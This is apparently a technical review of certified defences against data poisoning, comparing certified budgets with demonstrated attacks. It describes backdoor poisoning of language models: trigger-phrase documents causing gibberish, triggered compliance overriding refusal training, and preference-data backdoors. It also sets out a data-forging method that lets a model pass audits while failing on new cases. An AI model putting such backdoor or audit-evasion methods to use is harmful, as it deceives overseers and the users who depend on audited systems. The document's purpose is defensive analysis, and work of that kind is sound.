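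Certified classifiers are probably in a worse position than these programs. The developers of IronFleet and CompCert proved properties of code that runs, whereas Levine and Feizi proved a theorem about an algorithm and then wrote code meant to follow it, with no proof connecting the two. They were careful enough to catch the scaling error in the borrowed code, but another team might miss it.

### Attacks outside the threat model

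A proof cannot show that an attacker will stay within the threat model, because that depends on the attacker and on the security around the data. For example, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that attackers cannot modify existing data, an assumption that holds only while access controls keep intruders out of the database.

A single poisoned sample of a kind that a certificate doesn't cover can void its guarantee. To reach their budget of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi sorted the images and assigned them to the parts of the training set in turn, which makes the parts more equal in size than hashing does. This is safe against label flips, but one new image near the start of the order would shift the later images into different parts and so change nearly every model. The new image could also affect every model through their shared features, which an earlier training stage learned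 from all the images without their labels.

A spammer is unlikely to stick to label flips. He can send a message to an account he controls and mark it "not spam", which adds a new sample to the training data. The team running the filter would have to use the certificate against insertions, which covers far fewer changes, or show that such messages never reach the training data.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

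Levine and Feizi measured the drawbacks of splitting the data when there is no attack, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The total training time on one graphics processor is their training time per part multiplied by the number of parts.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of an average model | Accuracy of the vote | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
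| Digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | 5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 2.7 hours |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that the individual models lose, especially on digits, but not all. Levine and Feizi do not report the accuracy of one model trained on all the data, so the table does not show the full loss in accuracy. Their label-flip version gives a rough idea, because its models can learn from every image and only the labels are split up. With 50 parts it got 91% of the photographs right, 21 points more than the version that splits the images too, though a different network may account for some of that gap. Even on digits, the best voting classifier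 misclassified about 4% of images, compared with about 2% for the single network, already trained to resist evasion, that Szász and colleagues used as the host for their backdoors.

A 21-point drop in accuracy means more than 2,000 extra mistakes in every 10,000 photographs, even with no attacker. If the threat is an attack that flips one chosen prediction, the defender would cause far more errors than she prevents. This could still be worthwhile if that one prediction matters enormously and people catch the ordinary mistakes, or if the task is easy enough that splitting the data barely lowers accuracy. The models can train in parallel, so the main computational burden is running each new input through all of them. An email provider that split its data into 250 parts would run 250 models on every message.

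The defence can also interfere with other protections. A team worried about poisoning will probably want to remove suspicious data before training. If its filter compares each sample with the rest of the dataset, one inserted sample can change which others are removed. Those may belong to many different parts, in which case the one-vote argument fails. Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish filters that depend on the data from fixed filters, such as accepting only documents made up of approved words. A fixed filter tests each sample on its own, so the team can apply it before hashing without invalidating the proof. The team can also run a filter that compares samples separately within each part, where it becomes part of that model's training. But each part then contains few samples to compare, and a filter that would have detected 200 similar messages in the whole dataset may have only one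 to examine in each part.

### A conditional floor

The argument shows only that a certified output is the same as it would have been without the attacker's changes. This holds if the code matches the theorem and the attacker made no more than the certified number of changes of the covered kind. Under those conditions, even a new poisoning technique cannot change the output. The argument does not show that the whole system is safer than an undefended one, because the theorem compares the defended system only with itself on different data. Comparing the two systems requires measuring accuracy and estimating how likely attacks are.

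The protection also fails differently depending on which condition is false. If the attacker makes slightly more changes than the budget allows, the proof no longer applies, but the output may well stay the same, because the theorem assumes that every poisoned sample captures a model. If the threat model leaves out the kind of change the attacker makes, a single change may be enough to alter the output. If the code does not match the theorem, every certificate from that system is in doubt, even though the reported budgets look the same.

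Attackers can read the conditions too. A spammer who learns that he would need more than 45 poisoned samples to change a verdict may give up on poisoning and reword his message instead. The certificate has blocked one kind of attack, but its value depends on how much harder the others are, and rewording a spam message takes almost no effort.

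## Certified budgets compared with demonstrated attacks

Even a sound certified bound may be too low to stop an attacker. The argument's fourth premise is that the certified budget is large enough to matter, which depends on how much data an attacker needs to alter. Recent experiments on language models suggest that a few hundred documents may be enough.

### Budgets for image classifiers

Levine and Feizi summarised their 2020 results with the median budget, which is the largest at which their system classified at least half of the test images correctly with a certificate. The table gives their best median for each dataset. The label-flip figures come from the version of their system that assumes a more limited attacker.

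| Data | Training images | Insertions or deletions | Share of images | Label flips | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 645 | 1.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 9 | 0.018% | 392 | 0.78% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 20 | 0.05% | 176 | 0.45% |

A budget of nine insertions covers only four edited photographs. The budget for digits is much larger because a model can learn something useful from very few of them. The 509 comes from 3,000 models trained on about 20 digits each, and the nine comes from 50 models trained on about 1,000 photographs each. Splitting the photographs into 250 parts reduces the median to five. With 1,000 parts, the vote gets fewer than half of the test images right even without an attack, so there is no median to report.

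Later voting schemes improved on this only modestly. Finite aggregation (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022) raised the share of images certified at a given budget by up to three or four percentage points. *Run-Off Election* added a second round between the two leading classes and gained up to 4.7 points more on photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports a larger improvement from training the individual models better, which roughly doubled the budgets on photographs and tripled them on traffic signs. If those factors apply at the median, the budgets are now about 18 photographs and 60 signs.

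### Certificates for language models

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker reported much larger budgets for an assistant that chooses software tools. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, on each part. The median certified budget for preventing a call to any other valid tool was 249, which is 0.5% of the data if the attacker inserts or deletes examples and about 0.25% if the attacker edits them.

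Their formula needs checking before anyone relies on the 249. It should count the votes an attacker has to move to the target tool, but the algorithm as printed returns the number of votes the target ends up with. The two are the same if no model votes for the target to begin with. If 300 models vote for the right tool and 200 for the target, the attacker needs to move only 50 or 51 votes, but the printed formula gives 250, as it does for any split of the 500 votes between two tools. Their formula for groups of prompts does subtract the target's existing votes, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

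A model can learn to call tools from 100 examples because it has already learned language from a huge amount of other text. The certificate doesn't cover that text. All 500 models start from the same OLMo weights, so poison in that text could affect every vote.

The ensemble is also slow. Answering a request took 0.3 seconds with one model and 150 seconds with 500 models running in turn on one graphics processor. Running them in parallel would cut the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require much more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made the ensemble about six times faster, but the median budget fell to 163 and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

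In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker tried to certify that a chatbot would not start giving a known harmful answer. They divided a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers into 20 parts, which limits the certified budget to about ten changes, and tested three models with one to four billion parameters. They report certified validity above 90% at a budget of nine changes, but that figure depends on the counting method. The table shows the share of prompts for which nine changes could not make the first token match the harmful answer.

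| Model | Each prompt certified separately | 100 prompts certified together |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 55% | 99% |
| Gemma2-2B | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 39% | 93% |

The right-hand column shows how many prompts in a batch of 100 an attacker could corrupt with a single poisoned dataset if he has to spread nine changes over the whole batch. This is realistic for someone who wants to do widespread damage. An attacker who cares about one question can use all nine changes on it, so the left-hand column applies to him.

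Stability was harder to certify. With run-off voting, the part of the answer that no attacker could alter averaged about eight tokens at a budget of one change and about one token at a budget of nine.

### A backdoor test far outside the budget

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their chatbots by altering about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" In a single model, the attack raised the share of triggered answers that mentioned the chosen subject by 40 to 48 percentage points in the worst cases. In the 20-model ensemble, the increase was always below six points.

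The certificate does not explain this result. It covers at most about ten changes, while poisoning 10% of a large dataset almost certainly puts bad examples in all 20 parts and so reaches every model. In that case, the theorem does not rule out any output the attacker might choose.

Voting may still help here because it suppresses anything that most models don't do. If each of 20 models independently had a 40% chance of mentioning Tesla, a majority would mention it only 13% of the time. But if a stronger attack raised each model's chance to 60%, a majority would mention it 76% of the time, and voting would make the attack more effective.

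Shorter training is another possible explanation. Ghitu and Wicker gave the single model 5,000 training steps and each ensemble member 250, to keep the total equal, so the members may have had too little training to learn the backdoor as well. Testing a single model after 250 steps would have helped separate the two explanations.

The result suggests that the defence can work beyond its certified budget, though an attack designed specifically for the ensemble might do better.

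### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model trained from scratch, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each was the opening of an ordinary document followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They designed the documents to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

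The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, almost anyone can create such documents, because language models train on vast amounts of public internet text.

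Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples of it complying when the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments do not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as taking harmful actions in a particular situation, needs more poison. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

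### Percentages and counts

The same results look reassuring or alarming depending on whether one reads the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data:

| Result | Number | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Median certificate, photographs | 9 images | 0.018% of images |
| Median certificate, tool calls | 249 examples | 0.5% of examples |
| Backdoor, 600-million-parameter model | 250 documents | 0.0035% of tokens |
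| Backdoor, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens |

The tool-calling certificate cannot be validly compared with the attack on the largest model, because the two involve different systems. The certificate covers short fine-tuning examples and an ensemble of 500 models, whereas the attack used documents averaging 1,680 tokens against a single model with no defence. The result would also depend on the unit, since the certificate covers about 3,000 times as much poison as the attack used when measured by percentage, but slightly less when measured by count.

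A certificate gives an amount of poison that cannot succeed, while a demonstrated attack gives an amount that did succeed, using one method for one goal. We can't infer from the photograph certificate how many documents it takes to make a chatbot produce gibberish.

A fairer comparison would be with a certificate covering 250 documents inserted into a language model's original training data. Partition aggregation would replace the model with a vote among smaller ones, each trained on a separate part of the data. It would need at least 500 parts, and even then the certificate would hold only if every model voted the same way. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, so each part would contain 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the size of the smallest model they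 trained.

Such an ensemble would probably withstand far more than 250 poisoned documents. If each small model also needed 250 to learn the backdoor, an attacker would need 62,500 to backdoor half the models. But Souly and colleagues did not test models that small, and the certificate's worst-case assumption would still limit the guarantee to 250 documents.

### Limiting the attack by time

Counting samples makes little sense if an attacker can create as many as he likes, for example by opening more accounts to poison a spam filter or publishing more pages to poison web text. A defender could instead count the web domains or contributors an attacker controls, or assume limits on when the attack took place. Wang and Feizi (2023) take the last approach in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, using two measures. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned sample to the end of data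 collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last. The attacker can add or remove any number of samples within those limits.

The defence trains one model on each month's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. Suppose 24 monthly models vote on a message and the attacker started no more than eight months ago, so the 16 older models are untouched. If 13 of those vote "spam" and three vote "not spam", the attacker cannot change the verdict, because even if all eight recent models voted "not spam", the vote would be 13 to 11. If the limit is instead on how long the attack lasted, the defender makes a similar check for every period in which it could have happened. Each model can also train on several months of data, but then a short attack affects more models.

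Wang and Feizi tested this by sorting HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With a vote among 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, they could certify a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6–9 months. Accuracy was low even without an attack, because the categories changed over time. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54% of headlines correctly, and the vote did slightly worse.

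The proof assumes that an attacker cannot backdate samples. This is plausible for a spam filter, since the email provider records when each message arrives. But the owner of a web page can often put any date on it, so a defender who collects web pages would have to use the date she first saw each one, as Wang and Feizi suggest.

A time limit works well against an attacker who floods the data for a month, but less well against a patient one. Someone who published one poisoned document a week could reach 250 in under five years. Every one of the 24 monthly models would then contain some poison, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. The attack might still fail, because each model would see only four or five bad documents.

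### The most any defence could tolerate

Small budgets could mean that the defences are weak, or that the task makes strong defences impossible. Wang and colleagues propose a way to tell which. Their Lethal Dose Conjecture is that if even the most data-efficient learning method needs *n* clean samples to predict an input correctly, then no defence with a training set of *N* samples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. They don't specify the constant.

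Intuitively, a learner needs about *n* samples to learn the task. If an attacker has poisoned *N*/*n* of the *N* samples, a random selection of *n* will contain one poisoned sample on average, which leaves too few clean groups of that size to rely on.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for simplified tasks. In one, a learner can already sort inputs perfectly into *k* groups and only has to match each group to its label. The learner needs about *k* samples, and an attacker can defeat any defence by poisoning about 1/*k* of the data. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each answer separately. They also prove it for classes whose points follow Gaussian distributions that differ only in their centres. It is unknown whether the conjecture holds for photographs or language.

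If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The defender makes each part just large enough for a model to learn the task, which gives *N*/*n* parts and a proportional budget. In Levine and Feizi's best result on photographs, *n* was about 1,000 and *N* was 50,000, so there were 50 parts and the budget could not exceed 25. They certified a budget of nine. A better way of counting votes might close some of that gap, but certifying hundreds of insertions would require models that learn from far fewer photographs.

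Wang and colleagues achieved their improvement by training each model on automatically altered copies of its images, a standard technique called data augmentation. Each model then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on photographs, so the defender could split the training data into twice as many parts. On traffic signs, each model needed only a quarter to a third as much.

The conjecture also clarifies what happens as training sets grow. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did not make a single model harder to poison. An ensemble can split extra data into more parts of the same size, so its certified budget can grow in proportion. But developers usually collect more text to train a larger model, which itself needs more data. If *n* grows as fast as *N*, the certified budget does not increase.

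### Budgets that understated the protection

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual worst-case assumption that changing one sample gives an attacker control of a model's vote. It calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip to make each model in the ensemble vote for each other class, then finds the smallest total number of flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

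Suppose ten models all vote "spam" and ties go to "not spam". The usual method assumes that five flipped labels could change the verdict. If changing each model's vote actually took 40 flips, an attacker would need 200.

With ten parts, the usual method can certify at most five label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 on CIFAR-10 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On handwritten digits, they certified 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The usual method assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. When the parts are tiny, this is often true, so the new method's advantage disappears.

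Using fewer parts gave larger budgets for models trained with strong regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting individual samples too closely. With weak regularization, adding parts increased the budget. The new figures did not beat every earlier one, since Levine and Feizi had certified a median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 with a different classifier and 1,000 parts. Their median was also stricter because it counted misclassified images as failures, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues took theirs over correctly classified images only.

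The certificate can be calculated exactly because it covers only label flips and assumes infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour is mathematically simple. For a real network, the result is an approximation that improves with width. The method does not apply to inserted documents or images, so it cannot show whether nine insertions on CIFAR-10 is a similar underestimate.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the labels, and these often did better than ensembles of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, some of a single model's correct predictions were certified against around 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. A defender who faces only label flips and can use such a model may not need to split the data, and would then avoid much of the accuracy loss and extra computation that splitting causes.

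## The argument that narrow certificates create false confidence

Anyone who relies on a certificate as a floor has to assume that adopting it does not weaken the system's other protections. Cullen and colleagues doubt this, and their position paper argues that certificates may end up harming security. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" suggest absolute protection.
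2. People who hear these words assume that the protection extends beyond the threat model.
3. Because they feel protected, they neglect or drop other safeguards.
4. Attackers can use published certificates to plan their attacks.

The first three steps describe a harm that occurs only if all three hold. The fourth doesn't depend on the others, since an attacker could exploit a certificate even if every defender understood it perfectly.

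Cullen and colleagues wrote mainly about evasion and list backdoors among the attacks their definitions exclude, so each step of their argument needs to be checked separately for poisoning.

### The promise in the word "certified"

Cullen and colleagues think that readers get an impression of complete protection partly from the methods' name and partly from researchers describing them as guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does. An evasion certificate usually covers much less. It typically applies only to pixel changes up to a certain total size, so it is unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates or shifts the image.

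Even for pixel changes, the certified limit depends on how we measure distance. A CIFAR-10 image is a small colour photograph made up of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a certificate covers any change with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of up to 0.5. An attacker who changes every number by the same amount reaches that limit at 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009, which is a little over two steps on the usual 0-to-255 colour scale. Changing every number by three steps would be hard to see, but the certificate wouldn't cover it. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion formula and warn that such mismatches can create an unfounded sense of security.

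With poisoning, the equivalent mistake is to ignore which kind of change the certificate counts. Someone who remembers that Levine and Feizi's photograph classifier is "certified against 392 poisoned samples", but not that the certificate covers only flipped labels, will overestimate what it can withstand. The first step of the argument therefore seems at least as plausible for poisoning as for evasion. But Cullen and colleagues did not measure how people understand the word "certified", and they call for research on how the framing of certificates affects users' expectations.

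### What people believe about differential privacy

The closest evidence comes from surveys about differential privacy. Like a poisoning certificate, a differential privacy guarantee has a numerical strength, ε, and a scope that is easy to overlook. Companies and governments have spent years describing differential privacy to people who will not read its definition.

The scope of differential privacy's guarantee depends on who adds the random noise. In the central version, an organisation collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. In the local version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything. Both versions limit what a published chart can reveal about one person, but only the local version helps if a criminal steals the organisation's database, because the central database contains the true data.

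Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, ran two surveys with a total of 2,424 respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They first collected 76 published descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academics, and condensed them into six typical ones. In one, differential privacy is "the gold standard in data privacy and protection", and in another, people who join a dataset "incur almost no risk".

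In the survey that tested these descriptions, 1,208 people imagined being asked to share their salary with a pay-transparency initiative or their medical records with a research charity. Most read one of the six descriptions, and a control group read nothing about privacy. They then judged whether statements such as "a criminal who hacks the organisation could learn my salary" were true.

Every description of differential privacy made people expect protection against at least one kind of disclosure. The "gold standard" description nearly doubled the odds that a respondent thought hackers could not get the data, and the "almost no risk" description multiplied them by about 2.6. That belief was right under the local version but wrong in a typical central deployment, and most of the 76 original descriptions did not specify which version was in use.

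*Comprehension from Chaos* (2022), a study of techniques that let companies compute on data while revealing little of it, supports the second step of the argument, that people assume more protection than they have. Participants felt reassured that companies would see only averages and totals, although someone who chooses the right series of totals can work out facts about one person. Someone told that a model is "certified against poisoning", but not whether the proof covers inserted samples or only flipped labels, could make a similar mistake.

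But people also underestimate formal guarantees. Cummings and colleagues asked respondents which disclosures they expected from a system that used local differential privacy, which protects against all the disclosures in the survey. Respondents' expectations were correct for fewer than half of them. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) found that a surprisingly large number of people thought differential privacy protected them only from hackers, when it also hides their true answers from the researchers who collect the data. Participants also felt that they had understood the explanations but did badly on questions about them.

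The surveys therefore show that people often misjudge the scope of a formal guarantee, but not that they always overestimate it. An engineer who underestimates a poisoning certificate might waste effort defending against attacks it already rules out, which is a much smaller problem than the one Cullen and colleagues describe.

### From mistaken beliefs to risky decisions

A mistaken belief does harm only if someone acts on it. In the privacy surveys, the closest equivalent to dropping a safeguard is agreeing to hand over personal data, and here the results conflict.

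Cummings and colleagues found that none of the six descriptions made people more willing to share, even though each had raised their expectations. In their other survey, of 1,216 people, they stated the risks directly. Among respondents who worried about hacking, those told there was no risk of it had about three times the odds of sharing compared with those told the risk was high. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a description often raises expectations about a kind of disclosure that the reader doesn't care about.

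Smart and colleagues tested whether vague assurances persuade people to give up more data. After a first experiment with 365 people to find the clearest explanation, they asked 308 others to share their browsing history. Their software would supposedly check which of 200 websites each person had visited in the past year, then reverse some of the yes-or-no answers at random before sending them. The strongest protection would reverse each answer with a probability of 49%, leaving almost pure noise, while the weakest would do so with a probability of 1%, changing about two of the 200 answers.

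Some participants read a passage from Uber that did not mention the strength of the protection. Others read one adapted from Apple that gave ε as a number without explaining it. The rest read Smart and colleagues' explanation, which gave the number of answers, out of 200, that would probably change. The explanations had little effect on willingness to share, although people with weak protection should have shared more after reading Uber's version if vagueness creates false confidence. Fewer than a quarter of participants changed their minds after reading about the protection, and many said they trusted the research team or had nothing to hide.

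This counts against the false-confidence argument, particularly because participants believed they were sending their data. The researchers showed a fake progress bar and collected nothing. Cullen and colleagues cite the study when they call for research on framing, but it supports only their point about whether people understand the guarantee.

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) found that people respond to clear explanations of how strong a guarantee is. Its 963 US respondents imagined answering a company survey about whether their manager supported them. In the scenario, they wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation. The company would add noise to the number of "no" answers before showing it to the manager, who already knew that everyone else would answer "yes".

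One explanation gave the chances in plain numbers. It said how many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to conclude that the respondent had answered "no":

| ε | If you don't take part | If you take part and answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 |

With ε at 0.1, taking part barely changes what the manager will think. With ε at 4, it almost gives the respondent away.

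In this survey, people who read these numbers had more than twice the odds of sharing compared with people who read an established description that left out ε. They also became less willing to share as the protection weakened. Both results are evidence against the idea that hiding a guarantee's limits makes it more persuasive.

A different explanation in the same study had a more worrying result. It showed people five examples of the noisy report the manager might receive if they took part, and five if they didn't. These respondents did worst on questions about the risk but were the most willing to share, with nearly four times the odds of the group that learned nothing about ε. So a concrete, accurate explanation can reassure people without helping them understand the risk.

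*The Importance of Being Earnest* (Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people respond to baseless assurances. In randomized trials, 1,457 participants read about a marketplace for personal data. One group read that it used secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Another group read about an invented privacy technology, and a control group read about something that was not a privacy technology. Both the real and the invented technology increased people's trust and willingness to share.

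Agahari and colleagues conclude that the technology's general description shapes how people see it, and its name does not. If the same is true of certificates, replacing "certified" with a more modest word would do little unless the surrounding explanation changed too.

The four studies are hard to reconcile because they differed in the kind of data requested, the technique described and the wording used. Smart and colleagues made what looked like a real request and found almost no effect, whereas Nanayakkara and colleagues asked people what they would do in an imagined situation. The surveys provide stronger evidence that people misunderstand formal guarantees than that this misunderstanding changes what they do.

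### Safeguards that a team might drop

The third step, about people who run machine-learning systems, is the weakest part of the argument. Cullen and colleagues reason that a company confident in its certified model might see no need for other security measures, and that small organisations may be able to satisfy an auditor just by recording their certificates. Both claims are plausible, but Cullen and colleagues give no example of a team that did either, and the privacy surveys asked members of the public about their own data. None of this work tests whether engineers, auditors or buyers who see a poisoning certificate relax their other precautions.

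If narrow certificates do create false confidence, the consequences would be particularly bad for poisoning, because a poisoning certificate is useful only when something else limits how much data an attacker can change. Suppose a spam verdict has a certified budget of 45 reports, and the email provider trains on at most five reports from each new account. An attacker needs ten accounts to exceed the budget. If the team removes the five-report limit because the filter is certified, one account is enough. The certificate is still valid, but the team no longer has its reason to believe that an attack would stay within the budget.

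A certified defence can also displace another safeguard even when nobody is overconfident. A team that fully understands partition aggregation may still have to stop screening each sample against the whole dataset, because such filtering invalidates the proof. This conflict is part of the defence's design, so labelling the certificate's limits more clearly would not help.

A narrow certificate could also make a team more careful. To decide whether a budget of 45 samples is enough, the team has to ask how many samples one person could plausibly control, which may lead it to limit new accounts or log who contributed what. The arguments on either side can't show which effect is more common, because that depends on how real teams behave.

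### Models that passed their audit and then failed

The surveys leave open whether experts also misread formal guarantees. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. The paper covers certificates in which a company uses cryptography to prove to an auditor that a secret model meets some standard.

The running example is an insurer that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to know that the model is accurate, but the insurer doesn't want to reveal the model. The insurer therefore publishes a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can see the model inside, and the insurer can't swap it for another one later. The insurer then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the model in the envelope gets, say, 95% of the auditor's test cases right. The proof reveals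 nothing else about the model. Customers can later demand proof that the same model decided their claims.

The cryptography does what it promises. The gap is that the proof covers only the auditor's test cases, and the insurer may have seen them before sealing the envelope. If it would rather deny claims, it can forge its training data in three steps:

1. It puts every audit case into the training data with the correct answer.
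2. For each audit case and each numerical feature, it adds two near-copies, one with that feature slightly higher and one slightly lower, and labels both "deny".
3. It trains an ordinary decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and keeps adding questions until every final group contains only one answer.

Suppose one audit case is a valid claim for $2,000, and its forged copies are for $1,999 and $2,001. To separate the three, the tree must approve only a narrow range around $2,000. The same happens for every other feature. Luck and colleagues prove that the finished tree approves a claim only if all of its features are very close to those of some audit case. The tree therefore classifies every audit case correctly but denies nearly everyone else. An audit set of 1,000 cases with ten features would need 20,000 forged copies.

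The insurer could even prove that it trained the model honestly, because it was dishonest only in preparing the data, which it did before anything the auditor checks.

Luck and colleagues tried this on six public datasets, including census, credit and criminal-justice records. They held back 30% of each dataset as fresh data and gave the auditor 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smallest dataset. Here the attacker wanted the model to be as inaccurate as possible, so instead of always writing "deny", the attacker reversed the correct answers on the forged copies and on ordinary training data. A model could then score over 99% on the audit cases but under 30% on fresh cases from the same source, where guessing yes or no at random would score about 50%.

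The same approach defeated fairness audits. On three of the datasets, the model treated men and women almost identically in the audit cases and almost completely differently in new ones. The attack also worked when the company knew only a small part of the audit data. Checking whether the company's training data resembled the audit data did not help, because the attacker can add more copies of the audit cases until the averages match. Luck and colleagues prove that this will always get past Welch's *t*-test, a standard comparison of averages.

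Another attack doesn't need the audit data. One published scheme lets a company prove that it trained its model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each record. If the company copies one person's record many times, each copy gets its own limit, and the person's total exposure can be far greater than the certificate suggests. Poisoning certificates can be misread in a similar way, because a budget of 45 samples doesn't specify how many people it would take to contribute them.

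Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were open to forged data. Three others did not specify the audit closely enough to tell whether they were vulnerable, but their papers discussed using public datasets, which a company could study in advance. The remaining three could withstand the attack, although their proofs also covered only the cases checked.

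The repair is for the company to seal its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. With 10,000 test cases, a model whose true error rate exceeds the permitted limit by more than four percentage points would pass less than 0.1% of the time. This doesn't fix the differential-privacy scheme, because the company still chooses the training data there.

Luck and colleagues stress that the earlier schemes are technically correct, but the schemes' proofs establish something narrower than an auditor needs. Cullen and colleagues fear this pattern, and here specialists publishing at leading conferences overlooked it. The experiments used mainly decision trees, with preliminary results for neural networks, and they do not show that any real company has cheated this way.

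### Outside poisoners and dishonest providers

In Luck and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is the company that trains the model, and the defender is an auditor who can see neither the model nor the data. Data poisoning usually involves an outsider who slips bad samples into the training data, with the company as the defender.

That makes the attacker much stronger. A poisoning certificate holds only up to a limit, such as 45 insertions, but a dishonest company can forge its entire training set, set the model's parameters by hand, or ignore an instruction to use a certified defence. So we can't use the fall from 99% to 30% to estimate what a spammer could do to a certified filter.

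The experiments matter for customers who rely on someone else's poisoning certificate. Suppose an email provider sells its spam filter to other firms and has secretly agreed to let one advertiser's messages through. Before splitting the training data among 250 models, it relabels all the advertiser's messages as "not spam". All 250 models then vote to deliver them, which gives the largest possible certified budget, 125. The certificate is valid, since 125 further changes by an outsider would not alter the result. But it doesn't protect the customer against the provider, and a customer who takes "certified against poisoning" to mean that the training data are trustworthy has misread it.

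### What an attacker learns from a published budget

An evasion attacker can learn from a certificate which alterations would fail. A poisoner gains less from certificates, because the usual threat model assumes the poisoner can already work out the budgets.

But that assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker. A real spammer has never seen an email provider's training data, so he would learn something new from a published budget.

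An attacker would benefit most from learning which targets are easy. Suppose the filter blocks two versions of his scam email. If the provider shows a budget of 60 beside one verdict and 3 beside the other, he knows to build his poisoning campaign around the second. Spam filters retrain regularly, so this week's budgets are a rough guide to next week's.

How much this matters depends on what else the provider reveals. In partition aggregation, the budget is half the winner's lead, so anyone who can see the vote count learns nothing new from the certificate. A median budget over a whole test set is also fairly harmless, because it doesn't identify weak points. This is the easiest of the argument's four steps to address, since the provider can keep the budgets for individual messages private.

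### Whether partial protection is still worth having

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't provide complete security. But they think certificates will very likely lead to security theatre, because a supposed proof of safety encourages complacency and draws attention away from other measures. They don't estimate how often this would happen.

A narrow certificate can leave a system less safe if it leads the team to abandon another defence. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 people try to poison a spam filter, and screening the accounts that send reports stops 60 of them, so 40 attacks get through. Suppose also that a certificate would rule out 20% of the attacks screening catches and 20% of those it misses. Then 32 attacks would get through with both defences, and 80 with the certificate alone. If *q* is the chance that adopting the certificate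 leads the team to abandon screening, the expected number of attacks that get through is 32 + 48*q*, which exceeds 40 once *q* is more than one in six.

More generally, if the certificate covers a share *c* of attacks and the other safeguard stops a share *s*, the certificate does more harm than good when *q* exceeds

*c*(1 − *s*) / ((1 − *c*)*s*)

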